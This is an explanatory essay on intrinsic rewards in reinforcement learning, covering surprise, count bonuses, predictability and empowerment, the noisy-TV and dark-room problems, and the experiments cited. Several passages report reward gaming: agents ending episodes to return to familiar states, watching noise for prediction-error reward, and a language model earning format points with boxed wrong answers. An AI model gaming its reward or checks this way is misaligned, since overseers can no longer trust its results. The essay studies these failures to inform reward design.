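# Novelty, control and predictive power in intrinsic rewards

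## Intrinsic rewards and four test machines

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Usually this number measures success at a task someone has set, as points do in a game. An intrinsic reward does not depend on a task. The program computes it from its own experience, for instance from how badly it predicted what it just saw, or from how much its actions changed what it saw next. Researchers use intrinsic rewards to make programs explore, and to let them learn skills before they are given a use for them.

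It has proved hard to decide which property of experience to reward. A program rewarded for surprise will watch a television full of static forever, since nobody can predict static (the noisy-TV problem). If the program is instead rewarded for being right, it can stay in a dark, silent room and correctly predict more darkness (the dark-room problem). Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, compares the two places, following an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's curious agent finds both boring, because the screen has no pattern to discover and the room has only one, which the agent learns at once. That seems the right result in both cases, but it is difficult to write down a reward that produces it.

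### Agents, models and rewards

An agent is whatever chooses the actions. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a board position, and picks an action, which may change the world. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The rule may involve chance. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write π(a|o) for the probability that the agent takes action a after observation o.

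Many agents also have a world model, which predicts what they will observe. In Susanne Still's *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning* (2007), the agent compresses its history of observations into an internal state s and uses the same history to choose an action a. It then predicts its future observations z from s and a, as a probability distribution P(z|s,a). The prediction includes the action because actions affect what the agent observes next. A model that left out the action would have to treat its effects as random.

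Task reward, also called extrinsic reward, comes from a designer who has turned a goal into a number. It is often sparse. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, by an estimate that Nagel cites, random play reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts, and an agent that learns only from that reward will learn nothing for a very long time. The usual remedy is to add the two kinds of reward together. Hou and colleagues write the total as

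r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ the intrinsic reward, and β a weight that the designer picks.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that the agent compute an intrinsic reward only from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. A reward computed from the true map of a maze would fail this test. A reward can also be internal to the agent without being intrinsic. A robot may read its battery level from an internal gauge, but if its designer rewards it for staying charged, staying charged is still an assigned need. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) draws this distinction between internal and intrinsic, and adds that an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, regardless of the agent's past experience, while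 many intrinsic rewards are not. The same event can earn a large reward the first time and none the hundredth time, because the agent has changed in between.

### Measuring uncertainty

Three quantities from information theory do most of the work. The entropy of a random outcome Y is its average uncertainty:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum is over the possible outcomes, and entropy is measured in bits. For a fair coin, each side contributes ½ × 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads twice as often as tails, heads contributes ⅔ × 0.585 and tails ⅓ × 1.585, for a total of 0.918 bits. Someone who always bets on heads now wins two times in three, but the entropy is still over nine tenths of the fair coin's. Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain.

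Conditional entropy, H(Y|Z), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result, but is right only two times in three. A listener who hears "heads" should give heads a probability of ⅔. The listener is then as uncertain as with the lopsided coin, so H(Y|Z) is 0.918 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

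I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

The unreliable report therefore carries 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits of information about the coin. The measure is symmetric (the coin carries just as much information about the report) and never negative. A single report can still have a negative value, because 0.082 is an average over many tosses. By the same logarithms, a correct report is worth +0.415 bits and a wrong one −0.585 bits.

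What the formula measures depends on which two variables go into it. Belikov describes an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its action carries a lot of information about the room it is in, though it may have no influence on where it ends up. Measuring influence requires comparing the action with what happens afterwards, given where the agent started.

### The four machines

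In *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, Still and Precup tested their proposal on a world with two states and two actions, STAY and FLIP. In one state the actions always work, while in the other, either action leaves the agent in a state picked by a fair coin. They said the objective would be wrong if the best policy was to stay in the reliable state forever. In a world this small, one can calculate exactly which behaviour a reward favours and compare the result with a judgement made on other grounds.

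The four machines below serve the same purpose. Each has a display that shows 0 or 1 at every step.

- The constant machine always shows 0.
- The coin machine shows the result of a fresh flip of a fair coin.
- The button machine has two buttons, 0 and 1, and shows whichever one the agent pressed.
- The pattern machine repeats a pattern of three bits, such as 011011011. A single uniform draw at the start picks the pattern from the eight possible ones, and the agent does not know which it is.

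The agent knows these rules, so the pattern is the only thing it doesn't know. It watches one machine at a time and can switch to another at any point.

The machines' displays can look very alike. For its first three steps, the pattern machine is statistically identical to the coin machine, since a uniform draw from eight patterns is equivalent to three fair flips. It begins to repeat at the fourth step. Two of the eight patterns, 000 and 111, give a display that never changes. To an observer who sees only the display, the button machine looks like the coin machine if the agent presses at random, and like the constant machine if the agent presses 0 every time. Random pressing differs from random flipping in that the agent knows which button it pressed, but a reward computed from the display alone cannot reflect that difference.

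### Noise and ignorance

Before the first symbol appears, the coin machine and the pattern machine each leave the agent exactly 1 bit uncertain about it. The two bits are of different kinds. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and more experience can reduce it. Irreducible noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much the agent learns. The standard way of splitting the total, as Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, sets it out, is

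H(Y|D) = H(Y|J,D) + I(J;Y|D)

where Y is the thing to predict, D the data so far and J some hidden fact about the world. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would trouble even someone who knew J. The second is the part that knowing J would clear up. On the pattern machine J is the pattern. Anyone who knew it could predict every symbol, so the whole bit is ignorance, and after three symbols the ignorance is gone. The coin machine has no hidden fact to discover, so there the whole bit is noise.

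This account may be too tidy. Young proves that we can't say whether more data will remove ignorance until we say where the data come from. In Young's construction, every training example comes from a place where labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label at a second place. No amount of data from the first place helps to predict the label at the second, but one look at the second place reveals it. Similarly, an agent can watch a million flips of the coin machine and learn nothing about the pattern on the next machine. When an agent decides where to look, how much of its ignorance goes away depends on its policy, and so on what its reward encourages.

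Uncertainty depends on the learner as well as the data. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the two-way split conflates several distinct quantities. One of them is the uncertainty a model would have after unlimited data, which reflects the model's assumptions and need not match the randomness of the source. For example, a learner that can only count how often each symbol appears will treat the repeating sequence 011011011 as flips of a coin that favours 1 by two to one. It will remain 0.918 bits uncertain about each symbol however much data it sees, even though the machine producing the sequence has no noise.

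Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that a limited agent may do well to treat an outcome as random even when the initial conditions determine it. A real coin toss may well be an example. The coin machine avoids this issue because, by stipulation, nothing the agent could observe or compute would improve its forecast.

Real environments have no such stipulation, so an agent has to learn from experience which of its errors are worth pursuing. Hou and colleagues call this extremely challenging. They say that most existing methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or very large amounts of data to filter out noise, and that noise dominates exploration until it is filtered out.

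### Which machine, and for how long?

A good intrinsic reward should not favour the constant machine, which is a simple version of the dark room, or the coin machine, which is a simple version of the television. The choice between the other two is less obvious. The agent can learn something from the pattern machine, but only three symbols' worth. An agent that already knows the rules can learn nothing from the button machine, but it is the only one of the four machines that the agent can influence.

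*Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) calls exploration learning-driven when the agent seeks out states about which it still lacks information. Exploration is stimulation-driven when the agent seeks input that is rich but predictable, which requires it to have an accurate model already. Someone who cares about learning would want the agent to go to the pattern machine and leave after the third symbol. Someone who cares about rich and predictable input might see no reason for it to leave so soon, and might like the button machine at least as well. How long the agent stays at a machine therefore matters too, because a reward can rank the machines sensibly at the first step and badly at the hundredth.

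### The best policy and the trained policy

To say that a reward "favours" a machine can mean two things. It can mean that the reward's best policy spends its time there. The best policy is the one that maximises

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

the expected sum of rewards, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. What this policy does follows from the reward and the world alone, and for the four machines one can work it out on paper. But "favours" can also mean that an agent trained on the reward ends up at that machine. This is a question about a learning process, and its answer depends on the algorithm, the starting point and the time available. Evidence on one question is weak evidence on the other. An agent that never watches static may have a sound reward, or it may simply not have found the television.

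The policy an agent learns often differs from the optimal one. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026), a review, notes that algorithms of this kind all aim at an optimal policy but rarely guarantee reaching it. Most often they settle in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the best policy under certain conditions, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that these conditions fail for agents in the real world, which cannot safely try everything even once. In practice, reward strengthens whatever led the agent to it. Turner also concludes that trained agents will not, in general, make reward their goal. This claim is much more contested, and the point about the theorems does not depend on it.

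In the button machine, the gap appears when an agent's early policy always presses 0. However large the reward for using both buttons, the agent never receives it, so training has no such behavior to strengthen. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same effect in language model training. A model that cannot yet solve a set of problems, but can easily put a number in a box, earns the points for format and learns to produce neatly boxed wrong answers.

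An intrinsic reward can fail to bring an agent back to the rare states it discovers. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to place an object on a shelf, and gave it a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. Grasping the object was among the rarest things the arm did, so it brought some of the largest bonuses. The arm discovered how to grasp in all 20 runs, but in 18 of them it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it merely touched it. The researchers think the likely cause is derailment, in which random exploratory actions knock the agent off a long and precise route before it can return to the rewarding state. They also describe detachment, which happens because the bonus shrinks with every visit. An agent leaves a promising region, forgets the way back, and has already used up the reward along the route.

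Even the way a program estimates the reward can create the gap. Belikov considers a reward with two parts, one for the variety of states the agent reaches and one for how predictable each state is from the state and action before it. A common method estimates variety over a whole batch of episodes at once, so every episode in the batch receives the same credit for variety, including those that added none. Only the credit for predictability differs between episodes, so training can improve only predictability, and the agent may end up revisiting a handful of easy states even though the formula rewards variety.

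## Rewarding surprise: why the agent gets stuck on noise

A simple way to make an agent explore is to reward it for novelty. The most direct measure of novelty is surprise, the extent to which a forecast failed:

r = −log₂ P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, aₜ is its latest action and oₜ₊₁ is what it sees next. The agent gets no reward for an observation it was certain it would see, 1 bit for one it gave a probability of ½, and about 10 bits for one it gave a probability of one in a thousand. For images, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used the squared distance between the features of the predicted image and those of the actual one. Up to constants, this equals surprise when the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, which is why much of the literature calls the reward "prediction error".

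A count bonus needs no forecast. It depends only on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s, and a common form is

r = 1/√N(s)

The first visit earns 1, the fourth ½ and the hundredth 0.1. State entropy, by contrast, scores a policy as a whole. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the reward is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

The entropy of the agent's state visits is largest when the agent divides its time equally among all the states it can reach. With eight such states, the entropy is 3 bits, and it stays at 3 bits however many times the agent has visited them all, whereas a count bonus shrinks with repeated visits.

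All three rewards make sense in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Surprise can then come only from ignorance. Once the agent has learned a transition, it has to move on to earn more reward. Count bonuses and state entropy bring the agent to every state it can reach, and it needs to try an action only once in each state to know what the action does there. *World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot et al., 2019) describes the hope behind prediction error, which is that the less an agent knows about what comes next, the easier it should be to learn something. This doesn't hold in a noisy world, where an outcome can be unpredictable even when the agent has nothing left to learn about it.

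### What the four machines pay

The coin machine gives 1 bit of surprise per step forever, because the best possible forecast gives each side a probability of ½. The pattern machine gives 1 bit on each of its first three steps and then nothing. The constant machine gives nothing to an agent that knows its rule. The button machine also gives nothing, as long as the forecast takes the action into account. If it doesn't, an agent that presses at random gets 1 bit per step because it fails to predict its own presses.

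With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the coin machine forever earns a discounted total of 100 bits, while watching the pattern machine earns 2.97. Watching the pattern for three steps and then switching to the coin also earns 100 bits, so rewarding surprise gives the agent no reason to learn the pattern or to avoid it. If the coin machine flipped eight coins at once, it would yield 8 bits per step. The agent would then lose 7 bits for each step it spent on the pattern, and its best policy would be never to watch it.

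Learning doesn't solve this, because average surprise has two parts:

average surprise = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

P is the true distribution of outcomes, Q is the agent's forecast, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the extra surprise from a wrong forecast. If the agent expects the fair coin to show 1 nine times in ten, its average surprise is 1.74 bits. Experience can remove the 0.74 bits caused by the bad forecast, but not the 1 bit of entropy. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that even with infinite experience, a trained agent's prediction error converges to the entropy of the transition, not to zero.

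The behaviour that the other two rewards favour depends on how the designer defines a state. If a state is a machine together with the symbol it is showing, there are at most seven states. Both rewards then lead the agent to visit all four machines, and it gives the coin machine no more attention than the button machine. If a state is instead the last ten symbols on a display, the constant machine has one state, the pattern machine has at most three once its display has filled, and the coin and button machines have 1,024 each, so neither reward distinguishes between those two.

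A count bonus can fail even without randomness, as long as the agent keeps seeing new things. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a television that steps through an infinite set of new images. The agent sees every image for the first time, so a bonus based on image counts never falls. *BAMDP Shaping* also treats watching television for prediction error as a form of reward hacking.

### Televisions in mazes and grids

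According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem of agents getting stuck on noise emerged soon after Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and he first tried to fix it by rewarding decreases in the error instead.

Burda and colleagues first showed how well plain prediction error can work as a reward. They trained agents on it in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no points and no signal that a game had ended. The version with learned features still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the wall becomes more complicated the longer the agent plays. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it earns more reward by staying alive.

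They then built a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the room. Agents that were also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long enough training. These agents could earn the goal reward throughout, which may have eventually drawn them away from the screen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do if it were rewarded only for prediction error.

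In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) removed the goal and measured only what the agent learned. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and each cell shows an image of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell's image never changes. In the right half, each pixel is randomly set to black or white with equal probability on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's model predicted the images in the left half. A model that guesses mid-grey for every pixel has an error of 7.07.

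| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on the learnable half (mean of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to images | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells (count bonus) | 5.59 |
| Nothing (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to positions | 2.22 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error abandoned the left half within a few thousand steps, and its model ended up no better than the grey guess. Random network distillation rewards an agent for its error in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network, and behaves much like a count bonus. Its results depended on the choice of state, as with the ten-symbol displays. It did about as well as a random walk when its input was the agent's position, but failed when its input was the image.

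The poor result for counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang observe that counting spreads visits without regard to what the agent can learn, but so does a random walk, which did far better. The setting also put every novelty reward at a disadvantage, because half of the world was noise, the agent started on the noisy side, and a random walk covers a grid without walls well.

### Hooked on noise

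All these agents were neural networks, so a flaw in their training might have kept them at the screen. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested agents that plan ahead using explicit hypotheses about the world. Such an agent gives each hypothesis ν a weight w, and forecasts an observation e by averaging over them:

ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e)

Two of the agents come from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, a 2011 paper by the AI researcher Laurent Orseau, which introduced an agent that needs no teacher to define its tasks. One version, Shannon, is rewarded with −log ξ(e), which is surprise. The other, Square, is rewarded with −ξ(e), which is also larger for less probable observations. If every hypothesis is deterministic, each gives an observation a probability of 0 or 1, so a forecast in between can only mean that the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. On the pattern machine, half of the eight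 hypotheses predict a 1, so ξ is ½. On the coin machine, the only hypothesis gives a 1 a probability of ½, so ξ is again ½. Both rewards depend only on ξ, so they are the same on the two machines.

In the "hooked on noise" experiment, the agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Aslanides put a noise tile next to the starting point. It showed random symbols from an alphabet so large that each symbol was less probable than anything else the agents expected to find. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and stayed at the noise tile. A third agent, rewarded for becoming less uncertain about which hypothesis was true, ignored the tile and explored normally.

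Aslanides designed that tile as a trap, but a second experiment produced the same behaviour without one. Its only source of noise was a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75, or 0.81 bits of noise per step. When the agents' hypotheses differed only in where the dispenser was, the Shannon and Square agents found it and stayed there, having explored about 66% of the grid after 200 steps. The information-gain agent explored 77%, partly because it had nothing left to learn after finding the dispenser and so moved at random. When the agents used a model that treated each tile separately, the information-gain agent explored 99% of the grid, Square 87% and Shannon 73%. Aslanides attributes Shannon's lower figure to the planner handling unbounded rewards poorly.

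The noise and the payouts were in the same place, so Shannon and Square collected more payouts than an agent that was trying to maximise them. Aslanides could not explain why that agent did so badly. But the result is a reason for caution about using game scores to measure exploration, since an agent can score well because the noise it seeks happens to be near the points.

The theory agrees with these experiments. Orseau proved that the Shannon and Square agents come to act optimally by their own standards in deterministic worlds. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that the original agent works only in such worlds, and that in others it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic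 environments* (2013) that the information-gain agent avoids this mistake, even when its hypotheses include every computable random world. This agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes.

The information-gain agent needs more computation than an ordinary Bayesian agent. In Aslanides's program, its planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, while the Bayesian agent's grows linearly. With infinitely many hypotheses, the ideal behaviour cannot be computed exactly for either kind of knowledge-seeker, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, for a finite lifetime, a program can approximate near-optimal behaviour for either kind, with answers that settle if it runs long enough.

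### Noise that the agent switches on

Some noise is easy to filter out. One method trains a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it, and then computes prediction error only on the features that this network uses. Leaves blowing in the background don't help to identify the action, so the features can leave them out. The method fails when the agent can change the channel on a television with a remote control, because a channel change is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, and the features therefore have to include the screen. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze, and it slowed down agents that used these features.

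A machine that flips a coin only when the agent pulls a lever would have the same effect. The agent controls whether the coin is flipped but not how it lands. Each pull earns 1 bit and waiting earns nothing, so the best policy is to pull forever.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* tries to remove the unpredictable part of an outcome before computing the error. Jarrett and colleagues explain the idea with a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on six and loses. The player couldn't have predicted this, but can work out afterwards that the die showed one to five, and given that fact the loss is obvious. Someone who didn't know the rules of the game could not have made sense of the loss even afterwards. They write each outcome as

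x′ = f(x, a, z)

where x is the state, a the action and z everything random. One network looks at the whole transition and produces an estimate of z. Another tries to reconstruct the outcome from x, a and z, and the agent earns the error that remains. This alone would not work, because z could simply be a copy of the outcome. The error would then be zero everywhere, even where the agent had a lot to learn. So the method adds a penalty for any information that z carries about the state and action. The networks learn to reduce the error and the penalty together, while the agent earns a weighted sum of the two. If the networks are flexible enough and training succeeds completely, this reward falls to zero for every transition the agent encounters, including the noisy ones.

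On the coin machine, z is the flip, and the reward disappears as it should. But an agent that already knows the rules would also earn nothing for the first three symbols of the pattern machine, because they are as random as coin flips given everything the agent has seen, so z can absorb them too. The method rewards an agent for learning how a world works, but not for discovering a hidden fact within it.

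The researchers tested the method in a maze with four movable blocks, using several kinds of noise and no task reward. Without noise, an agent rewarded for ordinary prediction error got past all four blocks. When the blocks moved at random, it rarely got beyond the second. When doing nothing filled its view with random pixels, it repeatedly chose to do nothing. The hindsight agent explored about as well in all these conditions as without noise. Random network distillation worked with the moving blocks but did much worse when the agent could switch the noise on. Each result comes from three runs.

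### How much noise is there outside the laboratory?

One could reply that these traps are artificial, because Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their games and had to build a television to demonstrate it. If real environments contain little pure noise, prediction error might be good enough.

The agent can get stuck on noise even when noise is rare. With a thousand pattern machines and one coin machine, the patterns hold 3,000 bits of surprise in total, so after at most 3,000 steps of watching them, only the coin still gives reward. The agent avoids getting stuck only if training ends before it runs out of things to learn, or if it never finds the coin. That may be why prediction error does well in large games, which take a long time to learn. But having a lot to learn doesn't protect the agent from a source that gives more reward per step than anything else, because the agent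 will prefer that source as soon as it finds it.

An agent can get stuck even when the noise isn't purely random. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the world causes the same problem. For instance, the learner that only counts symbols would earn surprise rewards from a repeating pattern forever. The relevant noise is therefore whatever the particular agent cannot learn to predict, and there can be a lot of it even in an orderly world.

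Some ordinary games also contain sources of noise that no experimenter added. In *Bank Heist*, banks reappear and bombs explode unpredictably, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by entering and leaving mazes and dropping bombs. Jarrett and colleagues found that the ordinary agent got stuck this way almost at once, while the hindsight agent scored far better. They also tested both agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky actions", a standard test that makes the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. A robot with an unreliable motor would also sometimes fail to carry out its chosen action. With prediction error as its only reward, the ordinary agent stopped discovering new rooms almost immediately, while the hindsight agent found most of them. The two did equally well without sticky actions.

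## Rewarding predictability or control: why exploration can stop

If a reward for surprise leaves an agent stuck in front of static, a designer might try reversing its sign:

r = log₂ P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

This reward is never above zero, and it is zero only when the agent predicted with certainty what it then saw. On the four machines, it is the negative of the surprise reward. The constant machine and the button machine therefore give zero reward from the start, while learning the pattern gives a total reward of −3 bits, so the best policy never looks at the pattern.

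A different reward, empowerment, measures how much the agent's actions can affect what it later observes. The constant machine is perfectly predictable, but no agent can control it, so it is one of the best machines under a low-surprise reward and one of the worst under empowerment. The two rewards are easy to confuse because an agent that controls its surroundings can usually predict them as well. An agent can satisfy either reward and still have a great deal left to learn.

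### The dark-room problem

The dark-room problem began as an objection to a theory of the brain. According to the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms survive by keeping down their free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than their surprise and is easier to compute. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, direct the objection at a related family of theories, on which the mind's core aim is to minimise the error in its predictions. In steps, it goes like this:

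1. An organism acts only to keep its surprise as low as possible over time.
2. In a dark, silent room where nothing happens, it can predict nearly everything it senses.
3. It can find such a room and stay there.
4. So it should go in and never come out.
5. People and other animals don't do this, and find long spells in such rooms hard to bear.

So the first premise must be false for people and animals. A designer of artificial agents doesn't need to go past step 4, which is already a reason not to use the reward.

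Hunger would not give an agent rewarded for predictability a reason to leave a dark room, because the agent could predict both the hunger and the death that follows. Klein (2018) makes this point in *What do predictive coders want?*, in a passage that Sun and Firestone quote: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

The best-known reply, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), denies step 2. It distinguishes the entropy of sensations, H(s), from surprise relative to a model, H(s|m). The model m includes the organism's body and nervous system as well as what it has learned. Average surprise is H(P) + D(P‖Q), and in the dark room H(P) is zero because the sensations never vary. But if the organism's model gives darkness a probability of only 1 in 100, every dark moment carries 6.64 bits of surprise, far more than the coin machine would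 produce. An animal built for daylight should therefore leave, while cave animals stay because they expect darkness.

### How much do the expectations explain?

This reply depends almost entirely on the agent having some expectations that experience cannot revise. Suppose an agent starts as if it had already seen 99 light moments and one dark one, and then updates its probabilities by counting. After 900 moments in the dark room, it gives darkness a probability of 0.901, and its surprise has dropped to 0.15 bits, because an agent that learns from experience gets used to the dark.

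How an agent minimises surprise also depends on what it expects. In the 2012 paper, a dialogue, Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match, all minimising surprise but assigning probabilities differently. One expects images made of blobs, and does nothing. Another finds untextured areas improbable, so it wanders the stadium until it comes across a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands football, works out that the pink blob in its image is an elephant on the pitch, and flees. Thornton objects that "reduce surprise" fits almost any behaviour until someone specifies the probabilities.

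Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, selects among models by the same standard and keeps the one with the lowest free energy. Clark objects that this comparison needs a niche and a period of time to average over, and he sees nothing in the theory that specifies either. I think Clark's objection is the harder one to answer, but Friston does not concede it. He holds that the models compete on how well they minimise free energy over time.

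Sun and Firestone compare the reply to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's explanation that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. An explanation of this form is either false or fits any behaviour. For example, if we can say that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, we can also say that they dance because they predict that they won't stand still.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) respond that the expectations are less arbitrary than this suggests. Organisms predict that they will be fed and watered, and act to make the prediction come true. Some of these predictions are innate, while others come from habit or from other people, and an organism can lose confidence in them if they keep failing. Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds a drip and a thermostat to the room,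 so that it meets every bodily expectation, and people still wouldn't stay. They argue that if the optimistic predictions also cover friends and hikes, the predictions are a list of the person's desires, which the theory was supposed to do without. They also point out that people often try to defeat their own predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, whereas an agent that fulfils its predictions would go on to drink too much.

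The charge of triviality matters less for artificial agents, because a designer can write down the expectations and see what follows from them. But the expectations then serve as a task reward. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, observes that in working models these expectations, built in as a distribution over preferred observations, function much like a hand-made reward function.

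Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, offer a reply that relies on planning. An agent that wants little surprise in the long run has to learn about the world now, even if learning is surprising. Formally, it chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy:

G = E[ −log₂ P(o) ] − expected information gain about the hidden state

Here P(o) is the built-in distribution over observations. The second term rewards exploration, but whether the agent leaves the room still depends on the first. Suppose P(o) assigns probability p to seeing 0. At the constant machine, G is −log₂ p. At the pattern machine, each of the first three symbols is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and gives 1 bit of information about the pattern, so G is −½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p) − 1. The pattern machine has the lower G only if p is below 0.8. At p = 0.99, G is 0.01 at the constant machine and 2.33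 at the pattern machine, so the agent stays at the constant machine.

### Where the world won't keep still

Step 3 of the argument is also open to doubt, since quiet places may be hard to find or keep. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents in worlds that kept disturbing them, with the reward

r(sₜ) = log p(sₜ)

where p is a running estimate, from the current episode only, of how likely the agent is to be in each state. This rewards sameness more than predictability. An estimate that only counts symbols goes on charging the agent for a repeating pattern, even once the agent can predict every symbol. The policy also receives the current estimate as an input, so it can accept some surprise now in order to make later states familiar.

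One test used a small version of *Tetris*, with a 4-by-10 board and three-square pieces. The estimate recorded how often a block filled each cell. Pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, so it can keep the board looking the same only by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly, without losing, and matched an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off.

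The researchers also estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited:

| World | Random actions | Minimising surprise | Seeking novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | 17.1 | 5.2 | 18.6 |
| *Doom* (defending a line) | 19.9 | −23.4 | 19.6 |
| *Space Invaders* | 206.5 | 196.3 | 208.4 |
| *Berzerk* | 180.0 | 177.1 | 197.2 |

These are means of three runs, and entropy can be negative when the states are continuous. In the first two worlds, disorder arises without effort, so seeking novelty achieves little more than random play, and only the agent that resists disorder needs skill. In *Berzerk*, disorder takes effort, so the agent that seeks novelty is the one that needs skill. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected their method to do badly on most Atari games.

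Even in the unstable worlds, the agents found a dark room by ending the game. Every new episode starts from a similar state, so dying early returns an agent to familiar observations. In *Doom*, the agents ended episodes as soon as they could, until the researchers made them invulnerable. In *Tetris*, they could end an episode by stacking pieces into a tower, so the researchers let the episode continue after a loss. The curious agents in *Breakout* had avoided losing because it leads back to the same kind of familiar start.

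Rewarding low surprise gives an agent little help in finding a better place than the one it knows. In the *HauntedHouse* maze, enemies chase the agent, but a room on the far side is safe from them. The doors on the way move between episodes, so an agent heading for the room faces more surprise at first. Agents trained only to minimize surprise did not explore enough to reach it. Agents that also received a count-based exploration bonus learned to search for the doors and experienced far less surprise later in the episode. Other agents switch between seeking and avoiding surprise.

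### Controlling what is out of sight

In those experiments the agent could usually see whatever was disturbing it. For an agent with a narrow view, looking away is easier than stopping the disturbance. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, built a world with an empty room and a busy one. The larger version has 15 by 15 cells and five moving particles. The agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it and can permanently stop a particle by tagging it. Agents that minimised surprise in the images they received often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

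The remedy was to measure the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the world. Let qₜ be its belief at step t about a latent state, meaning an internal summary of where things are, and let q̄ be the average of these beliefs over the episode. Then

H(q̄) = average of H(qₜ) + average of D(qₜ‖q̄)

The first term measures how uncertain the agent is at each moment, and the second measures how much its beliefs change. Suppose one particle wanders evenly over eight cells. An agent that hides has no idea where the particle is, so the first term is 3 bits and the second is zero. An agent that follows the particle always knows where it is, but its beliefs keep changing, so the first term is zero and the second is 3 bits. The total gets close to zero only if the agent stops the particle, which it first has to find.

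None of this works if the agent doesn't know that the particles exist, because then it has nothing to be uncertain about. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to seek out situations that the world model predicted badly, and used its experience to improve the model. This meant that the reward for low entropy did not have to encourage exploration.

The experiments compared several rewards in three worlds, with three training runs for each reward and 50 test episodes per run. Agents rewarded for information gain about the latent state found the moving objects and watched them, but mostly left them alone. The two rewards that produced the most control both used the entropy of q̄. With one of them, agents in a circular *Doom* arena kept turning and reliably shot the monsters that approached. An agent rewarded for low entropy of q̄ alone shot the monsters it could see, then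 kept swinging left and right over the area it had just cleared. It had made its own view predictable and stayed there, as in the dark-room problem.

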